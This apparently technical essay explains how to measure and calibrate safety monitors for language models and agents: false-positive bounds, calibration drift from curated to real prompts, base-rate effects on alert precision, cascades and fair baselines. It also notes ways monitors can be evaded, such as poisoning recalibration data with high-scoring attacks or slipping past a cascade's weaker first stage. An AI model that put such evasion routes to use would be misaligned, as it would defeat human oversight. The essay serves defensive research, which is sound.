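A monitor with a true FPR of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of raising no alerts on n benign prompts. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so if the monitor raises no alerts, 3/n is the approximate upper limit on its FPR at 95% confidence. For 500 prompts, the limit is about 0.6%. Supporting a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no alerts, and a single false alert among them raises the limit to 0.16%.

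A good monitor can easily fail a test that allows no alerts on 3,000 prompts. A monitor with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the claimed 0.1%, passes only 22% of the time, so a fair test of that claim needs several times as many prompts. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of fifty questions provide much less information than 3,000 separate questions.

The same noise affects the threshold. With 200 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the third-highest score, because only two prompts may score above it. A couple of odd prompts can therefore move it a lot. If an operator drew many such sets from the same population and set a threshold from each, the true FPR would fall between about 0.4% and 3.1% for 90% of them and exceed 1% for two thirds.

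Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the plain quantile rule by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 points of which about half were benign, and set each threshold so that no more than 5% of the benign points lay above it. The true FPR exceeded 5% for about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation (splitting the benign data into five parts and averaging the FPR over them) did no better.

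A small correction fixes the average. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the standard method, which gives each new prompt a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alert if p is at most α. Counting the new prompt as one of n + 1 raises the threshold slightly, so with 200 calibration prompts and a 1% budget, the second-highest score now sets it. The FPR, averaged over possible calibration sets, then stays within the budget for any monitor and any distribution of scores, as long as calibration prompts and new benign prompts come from the same population.

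But an operator has only one calibration set, and in this example the true FPR would still exceed 1% about 40% of the time. Tong and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which limits the chance of exceeding the budget to a chosen δ, such as 5%. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n calibration scores, the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ

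where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator takes the smallest k that brings this sum down to δ. With 200 prompts and a 5% budget, the threshold becomes the fifth-highest score, so only 2% of the calibration prompts lie above it. With 200 prompts and a 1% budget, no threshold qualifies, because even the highest score fails with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%.

| Budget | Smallest calibration set, FPR within budget on average | Smallest calibration set, FPR within budget with 95% confidence |
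|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to be the highest calibration score, so the monitor may miss many attacks that a lower threshold would catch. More data allows a lower threshold with the same guarantee. With 10,000 benign prompts, the number Karne used, up to 83 can score above the threshold under a 1% budget at 95% confidence, compared with 100 under the plain quantile.

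### Fifty-one safe responses

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares four activation probes with two text monitors on responses that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave to jailbreak prompts. Each example, which the paper calls a trajectory, is a prompt together with the full response. The paper sets the thresholds on 89 trajectories, 51 of them safe, and tests on 829, 483 of them safe.

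With 51 safe trajectories, the FPR on the calibration set can be 0%, 2.0%, 3.9%, 5.9% and so on in steps of 1/51. The targets of 1% and 5% are not among these values. Guan and colleagues point out the problem themselves and give the realised FPR beside every TPR:

| Monitor | Realised FPR, 1% target | Realised FPR, 5% target | TPR, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over tokens | 3.9% | 19.0% | 98.6% |
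| Probe, last token | 2.5% | 10.4% | 95.4% |
| Probe, highest rolling average | 6.8% | 12.2% | 96.2% |
| Probe, attention-weighted | 3.9% | 14.5% | 96.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 6.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% |

The mean probe catches slightly more harmful responses than Qwen3Guard but flags more than three times as many safe ones. Anyone who looked only at the last column would miss the extra false positives and choose the mean probe.

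Sample size alone probably doesn't account for the 19%. If the 51 trajectories were independent draws from the same population as the test data, a threshold at the third-highest score would give a true FPR above 12% about one time in 20, and above 19% only about one time in 500. But the trajectories may not be independent. The study split its data by prompt, keeping responses to the same prompt together, and several responses to one prompt give less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. All six monitors exceeded the 5% target, but they share the same 51 trajectories, so one unlucky draw could have raised every FPR at once.

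The study also ran the monitors while responses were still being written, with a check every 32 characters. Each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each response went through 20 independent checks with an FPR of 1% each, 18% of safe responses would trigger at least one alert. Successive scores are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the target FPR still has to apply to whole responses. Guan's group therefore calibrated on the highest score each safe trajectory reached at any check. This is the right quantity, but the group had only 28 safe trajectories to estimate it from, and the realised FPR ranged from 1.7% to 16.3% across the six monitors.

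### From curated prompts to real users

A larger calibration set reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a mismatch between that set and real traffic. Tehabsim's group designed *Beyond AUROC* partly to measure this mismatch. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals: MTK and a linear probe, both described earlier, GradSafe, and HiddenDetect. GradSafe computes the change that a prompt would cause in the model's weights during training (the gradient) and compares it with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states. They also tested windowed perplexity, which scores stretches of a prompt instead of the whole, as a baseline that needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

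The group ran all five on four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The attacks came from twelve jailbreak families, including random-looking suffixes, translation into Zulu, persuasive paraphrases and prompts that another language model had refined. For the calibration test, the researchers set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, the two collections of real users' prompts. The results on ToxicChat were:

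| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's FPR was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the budget. On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 pairs of detector and model, although one of the 19 was only at 5.2%. The remaining pair was again HiddenDetect on Mistral.

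These numbers show the effect of calibrating on curated prompts and don't correct MTK's published results. MTK's own evaluation used benign prompts from ToxicChat and set the threshold on part of its validation data, but the released code doesn't include that step, so Tehabsim's group could not reproduce it exactly. Their version of MTK did behave normally on curated prompts. On Llama-2, its FPR on held-out Dolly prompts was close to 5%, and it caught 92.9% of one suffix attack, compared with a published 95%.

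Two checks showed that the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than having only 200 of them. The researchers first calculated that if the calibration and test prompts came from the same population, the FPR would exceed about 9% by chance only one time in twenty. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairs exceeded that level, and most cases remained above the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers then calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, and the FPR stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold.

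MTK and the linear probe exceeded the allowed false-positive rate partly because their benign reference data also contains Dolly prompts. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resemble what the detectors learned to treat as benign. These prompts score low, which sets the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. Familiarity with Dolly can't fully explain the problem, because windowed perplexity has no such reference data and also exceeded the allowed rate on all four models. A few disguised attacks in WildChat weren't responsible either, since removing prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases changed little.

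The chat models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Some of the detectors are also adaptations. GradSafe, for example, officially supports only Llama-2 of the four chat models. But the general problem also appears in monitors that don't read a chat model's internals. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released prompt-injection classifiers. He set each threshold for an FPR of 1% on 399 ordinary benign prompts, or about four false positives, and then kept it fixed. On harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, the FPR was 46% for ProtectAI's classifier and 19% and 13% for two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. On harmless emails and tables, the rates were 40%, 15% and 3%, respectively.

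A threshold can also end up too high. Biswas prompted Qwen2.5-7B to act as a fourth detector and calibrated it in the same way. On the emails and tables, its FPR was 0.1%, a tenth of the budget. It missed 80% of one group of injections hidden in those documents, despite an AUROC of 0.91. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks within the budget. An operator who monitors both user prompts and retrieved documents should therefore consider a separate threshold for each.

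### Recalibrating on local traffic

The obvious remedy is to set the threshold on the traffic the monitor will screen. When Tehabsim's group recalibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4% across the four models. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts also transferred to the other better than the Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly.

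Recalibration restores the FPR but usually lowers the TPR. MTK's average detection rate over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3, with some families losing far more than others. The linear probe on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The earlier, higher rates came from thresholds that exceeded the 5% FPR budget on real users' prompts, so an operator who kept to that budget could not have achieved them. HiddenDetect's rate on Mistral rose from 3.7% to 9.4% because its Dolly threshold had been too high. With a 1% budget, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% on any model. A new threshold only moves a monitor along its ROC curve, so an operator who needs a higher TPR at the same FPR needs a monitor whose scores rank attacks above benign prompts more reliably.

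Real traffic also contains unlabelled attacks, which can distort the threshold. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of 1,000 logged prompts score above it, and five of the prompts are attacks with very high scores. Five of the ten prompts above the threshold are then attacks, and only five are benign. The real FPR is therefore about 0.5%, and the monitor misses attacks that it could have caught within the 1% limit. If the log contains twenty high-scoring attacks, all ten prompts above the threshold are attacks, and a new attack triggers an alert only if it outscores about half of the twenty.

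Bashari's group derived a general formula for this effect. With n₀ benign prompts and n₁ unnoticed attacks in the calibration set,

FPR ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of those attacks that score at or below the threshold. If all five attacks in the example score above it, F is 0 and the bound is 0.5%, as before. If the monitor fails to recognise them and they all score low, F is 1 and the bound is α · (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), which barely differs from 1%. Unnoticed attacks can therefore lower the FPR a great deal but hardly raise it. Bashari and colleagues observed the drop on nine datasets, and their analysis assumes that nobody is manipulating the calibration data. An attacker who knew when an operator recalibrates might send a burst of crude, high-scoring attacks to push the threshold up.

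Deleting the highest-scoring prompts from the calibration set removes benign prompts along with any attacks. If an operator deletes the top ten from 1,000 clean prompts and then sets the threshold to flag 1% of the rest, about twenty of the original prompts lie above it, so the FPR is 2% instead of 1%. Bashari's group recommend having people label the highest-scoring prompts, for example the top 50, and removing only the confirmed attacks. This takes little work because only prompts near or above the threshold affect its position.

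The benign prompts used to measure the realised FPR need similar care, since any hidden attack that the monitor correctly flags there will count as a false alert. WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so some of the false alerts that Tehabsim's group recorded on it may have been correct detections.

Between recalibrations, an operator can track the alert rate (the share of all inputs that trigger an alert) without labelling anything. If attacks make up less than 1% of traffic, a monitor that flags 27% of all prompts must have an FPR of at least 26%. Small shifts are harder to interpret. A rise from 1% to 1.5% could mean more false alerts or more attacks, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to find out which.

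## What an alert is worth when attacks are rare

Someone who opens a flagged prompt wants to know how likely it is to be a real attack. This probability is the monitor's precision, and it depends on how common attacks are as well as on the monitor's two error rates.

Suppose a service receives N inputs and a share π of them are attacks. The monitor flags TPR · πN attacks and FPR · (1 − π)N benign inputs, so

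precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If 100 of a million prompts are attacks, a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. Someone who reads every alert will see about 111 false ones for each true one.

The same formula is easier to think about as a ratio:

true alerts / false alerts = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

The first factor, here 1/9,999, describes the traffic, and the second, here 90, describes the monitor. Raising the TPR to 100% would only increase the second factor to 100, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from lowering the FPR. To reach a precision of 50% at the original TPR, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, or one alert per 11,000 harmless prompts. By the rule from the previous section, showing that the FPR is that low takes about 33,000 harmless prompts without a single alert.

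A real monitor can't keep its TPR at 90% while its FPR falls a hundredfold. The Gaussian model from the section on ROC curves shows how much it would lose. Each row below gives the TPR at the threshold where half of the alerts are real, with one attack in 10,000 prompts:

| AUROC | TPR at 50% precision |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 21% |
| 0.999 | 71% |

These thresholds lie so far out in the tail of the benign scores that the exact numbers depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Under that assumption, a monitor with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.95 catches only one attack in 200.

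### The argument from intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every one, its FPR has to be about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the TPR from 100% to 70% at that FPR reduces precision only from about 67% to 58%.

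Axelsson also considers an officer who could check 100 false alarms a day. If we group the records into 100,000 events, that allows an FPR of 0.1%. The workload is manageable, but at most two of the 102 alarms are real, and he expects that by then everyone would ignore the alarm. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If that carries over to people who review prompts, low precision also lowers the share of attacks caught, because reviewers who distrust the alerts dismiss some of the true ones.

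The lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) quote Axelsson's conclusion that a detector is limited by "its ability to suppress false alarms". They also quote his advice to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not the number of false alarms that were possible. The number of false alerts per true alert is such a measure, and it is more useful for planning a review team than the FPR, which divides by the number of possible false alarms.

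The absence of an alert looks reassuring however bad the monitor is, because nearly all prompts are harmless. In the million prompts, 99.999% of those the monitor doesn't flag are harmless, compared with 99.99% of all the prompts.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR as the threshold falls. In the ten-prompt table from the first section, precision is 100%, 100%, 75% and 57% when the monitor catches the first, second, third and fourth attack. Average precision, a common way to compute the area under this curve (AUPRC), is the mean of these four values, or 0.83. The AUROC is also 0.83, by coincidence. If each benign prompt appeared ten times, the last two precision values would fall to 23% and 12%, and average precision would fall to 0.59, while the AUROC would stay at 0.83.

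The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the test set as much as on the monitor. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a detector scoring at random has an area equal to the share of positives. That share is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.09 with ten benign inputs per attack. An average precision of 0.6 is poor on the first set and respectable on the second, so comparing two published values requires checking the class ratios.

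On a single dataset, ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that each point on one corresponds to a point on the other, and that a detector whose ROC curve is highest everywhere also has the highest precision-recall curve. When the curves cross, the areas under the two kinds of curve can rank detectors differently. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one detector ranks over half of the positives very high and does badly on the rest, while the other does moderately well throughout.

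| | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Second detector | 0.875 | 0.038 |

They also warn against joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines. Between two thresholds, false alerts accumulate in proportion to true ones, so precision drops quickly at first and then levels off. In one extreme case, a detector's only measured point was 100% precision at a TPR of 2%. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gave an area under the curve of 0.50, but the correct area was 0.031. This matters for guard models that return only a verdict and for language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10, since both leave wide gaps between points.

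Changing the class ratio doesn't require a new test set. The TPR and FPR don't depend on prevalence, so an evaluator can measure them on any mixture and then put the expected prevalence into the formula. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, write this as a weight on the false positives. If the test set has prevalence π and the evaluator wants the precision at prevalence π₀, then

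precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + k · FP), with k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

where TP and FP are the counts of true and false positives. With a balanced test set and an expected prevalence of 2%, k is 49, so each false positive counts as 49. Averaging this precision over the attacks gives an average precision for the chosen prevalence. The older method was to draw a random subset of the test set with the chosen ratio, compute the area on it and repeat. On a set of credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with the mean of 1,000 such repetitions and got very similar values.

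Reweighting assumes that the proportions of attacks and benign inputs change but the kinds of attacks and benign inputs don't. It also can't add information that is missing from a small test set. Two of the four attacks in the ten-prompt table outscore every benign prompt, so their reweighted precision is 100% even at a prevalence of one in a million, but that means very little with only six benign prompts.

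### Does rarity favour the precision-recall area?

Davis and Goadrich argue that ROC curves can make a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier make the same argument in biology. They are right about the plots, because a hundred extra false alerts among a million harmless prompts move a ROC curve too little to see but can halve the precision.

Many researchers have taken this to mean that the *area* under the precision-recall curve is the better measure whenever positives are rare. For *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the other 257 cited only works that don't make the claim. Papers most often misattributed it to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the curve but never say that its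 area is the better measure.

McDermott and colleagues then put the two areas in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of (FPR / alert rate)

AUROC and AUPRC both average over thresholds set at the attacks' scores. AUROC weights a given FPR equally at every threshold, while AUPRC divides it by the alert rate, the share of all inputs that score above the threshold. The same FPR therefore counts for more in AUPRC when the threshold is strict. If a developer fixes one mistake by swapping an attack with the benign input ranked just above it, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair ranks, while AUPRC rises more for higher-ranked pairs. On this account, the choice of metric depends on which mistakes matter, not on rarity alone. The paper recommends AUPRC when false positives are the more serious error, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.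 It recommends AUROC when misses are more serious, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and mistakes at the top of the ranking won't affect which patients the test misses.

I don't think this advice favours AUROC for safety monitors. A missed attack is usually far worse than a false alert, but the rarity of attacks can outweigh a very large difference in harm.

 

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert and one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. For the Gaussian monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, the threshold that minimizes expected loss has an FPR of 1.6% and a TPR of 57%. Lowering the threshold would add more than 1,000 false alerts for each extra attack caught. The operator therefore still works at the low-FPR end of the ROC curve, which counts heavily in AUPRC but very little in AUROC.

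The second criticism, that AUPRC favours groups in which positives are common, applies better to monitors. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% of cases positive, and repeatedly chose the best of several random changes to a model's scores. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group but, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made it worse in the second. Choosing by AUROC improved both. On real datasets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives. A developer who selects a monitor by AUPRC could similarly end up with one that works well in the language or product where most attacks occur and poorly elsewhere.

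The choice of measure matters most when positives are rare. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets, most of them roughly balanced, and the average rank correlation between any two measures was at least 0.81. On the datasets with under 1% positives, different measures often ranked different models first, although there were only four such datasets.

### Eleven evaluations and a 2% attack rate

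Test sets for safety monitors rarely resemble the traffic in these calculations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that check an agent's tool-call records for signs that instructions planted in an email or web page have taken over the agent. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. The eleven came from targeted searches, not a systematic review, so other evaluations may do better.

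The study then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of agent sessions. The test pool had 831 attacked sessions, 600 ordinary sessions and 225 hard benign inputs, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. For the trained detectors, the researchers set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also ran AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, and used its own decision rule. The precision at 2% comes from the study, and the precision at 50% follows from the formula above.

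| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision, 50% attacks | Precision, 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 74% | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network on tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 79% | 7.3% |
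| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 74% | 5.4% |

The second detector would look usable on a balanced test set, where four in five of its alerts are real. When 2% of sessions are attacks, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. An analyst who audits 1,000 sessions would receive 203 alerts, about 15 of them for real hijacks. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, only 0.4% of alerts would be real.

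These figures come from thresholds chosen to catch most attacks, and a stricter threshold would give higher precision. The same detector's average precision at 2% prevalence is 0.232, three times its precision at the chosen threshold. The 2% is also an assumption, because nobody knows what share of real agent sessions attackers hijack. The number of test sessions limited how low a prevalence the researchers could study.

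The kind of benign input affected precision as much as prevalence did. The second detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision is therefore 11.7% if all the benign sessions are ordinary, 7.6% with the benchmark's mixture and 3.9% if they are all hard. A developer could triple the reported precision by changing only the benign sessions in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend stating the mix of benign inputs and the assumed prevalence beside every precision figure.

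A text classifier that read the full content of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 benign sessions, so its precision on the test set was 100%. According to the study, it succeeded because of surface text left by the program that wrote the data. Zero alerts in 825 benign sessions are also compatible with an FPR of 0.4%, so the study's lower bound for precision at 2% prevalence is 77%. With one attack in 10,000 sessions, that bound would be about 2%.

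AlignmentCheck also shows that nearly equal AUROCs can come with very different alert precision. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, and its decision rule caught 90.0% and 88.3% of the hijacks. But it flagged 17.3% of the benign runs with Llama and 3.8% with Claude, so its precision at 2% prevalence was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. The Claude figure is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%) because there were only 392 benign runs. On AgentDrift, where Claude flagged far more benign sessions, the order was reversed.

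### What a false alert costs

Whether a precision of 1% is tolerable depends on what happens after each alert. Take the million prompts as one day's traffic and keep the TPR at 90%. With some invented limits, the operator's budget comes out like this:

| Response to an alert | Operator's limit | Highest FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the prompt | 100,000 alerts a day | 10% | 0.09% |
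| A person reads the prompt | 1,000 alerts a day | 0.09% | 9% |
| The service blocks the user | One wrong block per attack caught | 0.009% | 50% |

For the same traffic, the tolerable false positive rate varies by a factor of about a thousand, depending on what an alert triggers. A monitor with far too many false positives for automatic blocking may still be good at choosing prompts to send to a second model.

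Blocking is also a problem because false alerts add up over a user's prompts. At an FPR of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alert if the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems. False alerts in that domain will tend to fall repeatedly on the same security professionals, while most other users never see one.

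### A cheap check before an expensive one

Reading every prompt with a strong model is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues put the extra cost of using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 25% of the cost of running Sonnet. A cascade avoids most of this by running a cheap monitor on everything and passing on only the prompts that score above a low threshold. The cost per prompt is

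total cost = cost of first stage + f · cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that pass the first stage. Attacks hardly affect the cost because they are so rare.

Suppose the first stage is a probe that uses 0.1% as much compute as the model it protects, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The second stage uses as much compute as the protected model. Of the prompts that reach it, it flags 95% of the attacks and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

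| Stage | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Passed on by the probe | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Flagged by the second model | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The two stages together use 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or 5.1%, of the compute that the protected model uses. Attacks are nineteen times as common among the prompts the second model reads as among all prompts, and the second model raises their share again among the prompts it flags. Together, the stages reach a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.01%, close to the target from the start of this section.

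The example assumes that the second model has an FPR of 0.2% on harmless prompts that the probe has wrongly flagged, which are harder than average to classify. If its FPR on those prompts is 2%, the cascade raises 1,000 false alerts and its precision falls to 8%. Measuring each stage separately on ordinary prompts and multiplying the two FPRs will usually underestimate the cascade's FPR, so the two stages need to be tested together.

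In tests on prompts about biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade could cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades even did slightly better than the second-stage model alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first removed some prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. This advantage may not hold against a determined attacker. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the cascade's TPR can't exceed the first stage's, and an attacker only has to fool the weaker monitor. The researchers had not yet tested their cascades against such attackers.

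Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one raise an alert, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between. This cascade called Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. When attacks are rare, the upper threshold needs to be set carefully because the language model doesn't check the alerts above it. If 0.1% of harmless prompts score above that threshold, the probe raises about 1,000 false alerts per million prompts, however good the language model is.

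### Test sets and production traffic

Google DeepMind used the findings of Kramár and colleagues when it deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini products, but the error rates in the paper come from test sets, not from the deployed monitor. Some of the benign data is user traffic with personal details removed, which brings the false-positive figures closer to real use than synthetic prompts would. The headline error is a weighted sum of false positives and misses, with the most weight on false positives, and precision can't be calculated from it without the separate rates. The results of Cunningham and colleagues also come from test sets, with attacks that a program had transformed or that human testers had written against other classifiers. Their cost figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

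An operator can estimate some of the missing numbers from production traffic. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 10,089 alerts from the million prompts and find 18 real attacks, the estimated precision is about 0.9%. The TPR is much harder to estimate because the ten missed attacks are among the 989,911 prompts that the monitor did not flag. A reviewer picking from these at random would read about 99,000 prompts on average for each attack found.

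## Choosing baselines and comparing on equal terms

Catching 90% of attacks at an FPR of 1% is less impressive if a list of fifty keywords does the same on that test set. Evaluators therefore run simpler or existing detectors, called baselines, on the same data. What it shows when a monitor beats a baseline depends on which baseline was used and whether the two were compared on equal terms.

### Baselines from weakest to strongest

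| Baseline | Score | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | A random number | The detector's scores have some relation to the true class |
| Input length | Number of tokens | The detector does more than separate long prompts from short ones |
| Keyword list | 1 if a listed phrase occurs, otherwise 0 | It catches attacks that avoid the obvious words, or leaves harmless uses of them alone |
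| N-gram classifier | A weighted count of words and short phrases, with weights learned from labelled examples | It uses more than the vocabulary of the two classes |
| Perplexity | How badly a language model predicts the text | It catches more than odd-looking text |
| Linear activation probe | A weighted sum of one layer's activations | Its extra machinery adds something to what a very cheap classifier can read from the model |
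| Released guard model | The log-odds of "unsafe" | It improves on what an operator could install today |
| Capable general model, simply asked | The verdict, or the log-odds of "yes" | It is worth building, unless its only advantage is cost |

The order is approximate. For example, a perplexity filter caught none of the plainly worded AdvBench requests from the first section, while a keyword list would have caught many of them. Length and keywords take minutes to test, so there is little reason to omit them. An AUROC well below 0.5 for length also shows that length separates the classes, with attacks usually shorter than benign prompts. N-gram classifiers deserve particular attention because they sometimes perform as well as activation probes.

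These baselines test whether a detector is useful, but they can't show that the idea behind it is the reason. Suppose a developer invents a new way to combine a probe's scores over the tokens of a prompt, and the probe then beats Llama Guard. It might have won because of its training data or the choice of layer. To test the idea, the developer needs an ablated version, which is the same detector with only the new part removed or replaced by something ordinary. Replacing the part is often better than removing it. For example, if the new part is a thirty-token instruction added to the prompt, removing it also makes the prompt shorter, and the extra tokens may help regardless of their content.

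### The same data and the same effort

Comparing two detectors trained on different data doesn't isolate the effect of their methods. An evaluator can retrain a probe or an n-gram classifier on the new detector's training set, but usually can't do this with a released guard model. The new detector may therefore outperform a guard model because its training data happen to resemble the test set.

Unequal tuning is harder to see. A developer may spend weeks on the new detector and an afternoon on the baseline. Tillman and Mossing write that their results probably understate how well simply asking the model works, because they put little work into the wording and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also report that, anecdotally, a much smaller moderation model fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks. They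 didn't formally include that model as a baseline.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors from 17 developers, including general models prompted to judge harm. Waibl and colleagues first tried several instructions for these models on 1,400 prompts. With a short instruction, GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.5% of the time. With a longer instruction that described a moderation policy, the figures were 86.1% and 84.5%, which cut the gap from 19 points to under 2. The benchmark then used the short instruction for every general model. Giving every model the same instruction doesn't tune each one equally well, and Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that their choice understates what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do.

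Both detectors should also be scored on the same test items. This can fail when a model refuses to classify a prompt or returns an unusable answer. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b gave a verdict on only 13,960 of 19,049 prompts in the jailbreak test, and the benchmark computed its rates without the rest. Its detection rate of 67.3% is therefore based on a different, possibly easier, set of prompts than the other models' rates. An operator still has to handle inputs that get no verdict, so a fairer comparison would count each one as an alert or a pass, depending on what the operator would do.

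Reports of cost need as much detail as reports of accuracy, because the cost of a model can depend heavily on how it is run. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, cost about $0.13 per 1,000 prompts when Waibl and colleagues ran it on one prompt at a time. The much larger gpt-oss-120b cost $0.06 through a commercial service. Running Qwen3Guard on many prompts at once cut its cost to $0.004, which made it much cheaper than gpt-oss-120b instead of about twice as expensive.

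### Matching the false-positive rate

Comparing monitors at their default thresholds can rank the worse one higher, because developers choose those defaults for different customers. For example, suppose two monitors follow the Gaussian model from the section on ROC curves. The first monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 and a default threshold with an FPR of 0.1%. The second has an AUROC of 0.95 and a default threshold with an FPR of 10%.

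| | Careful monitor | Eager monitor |
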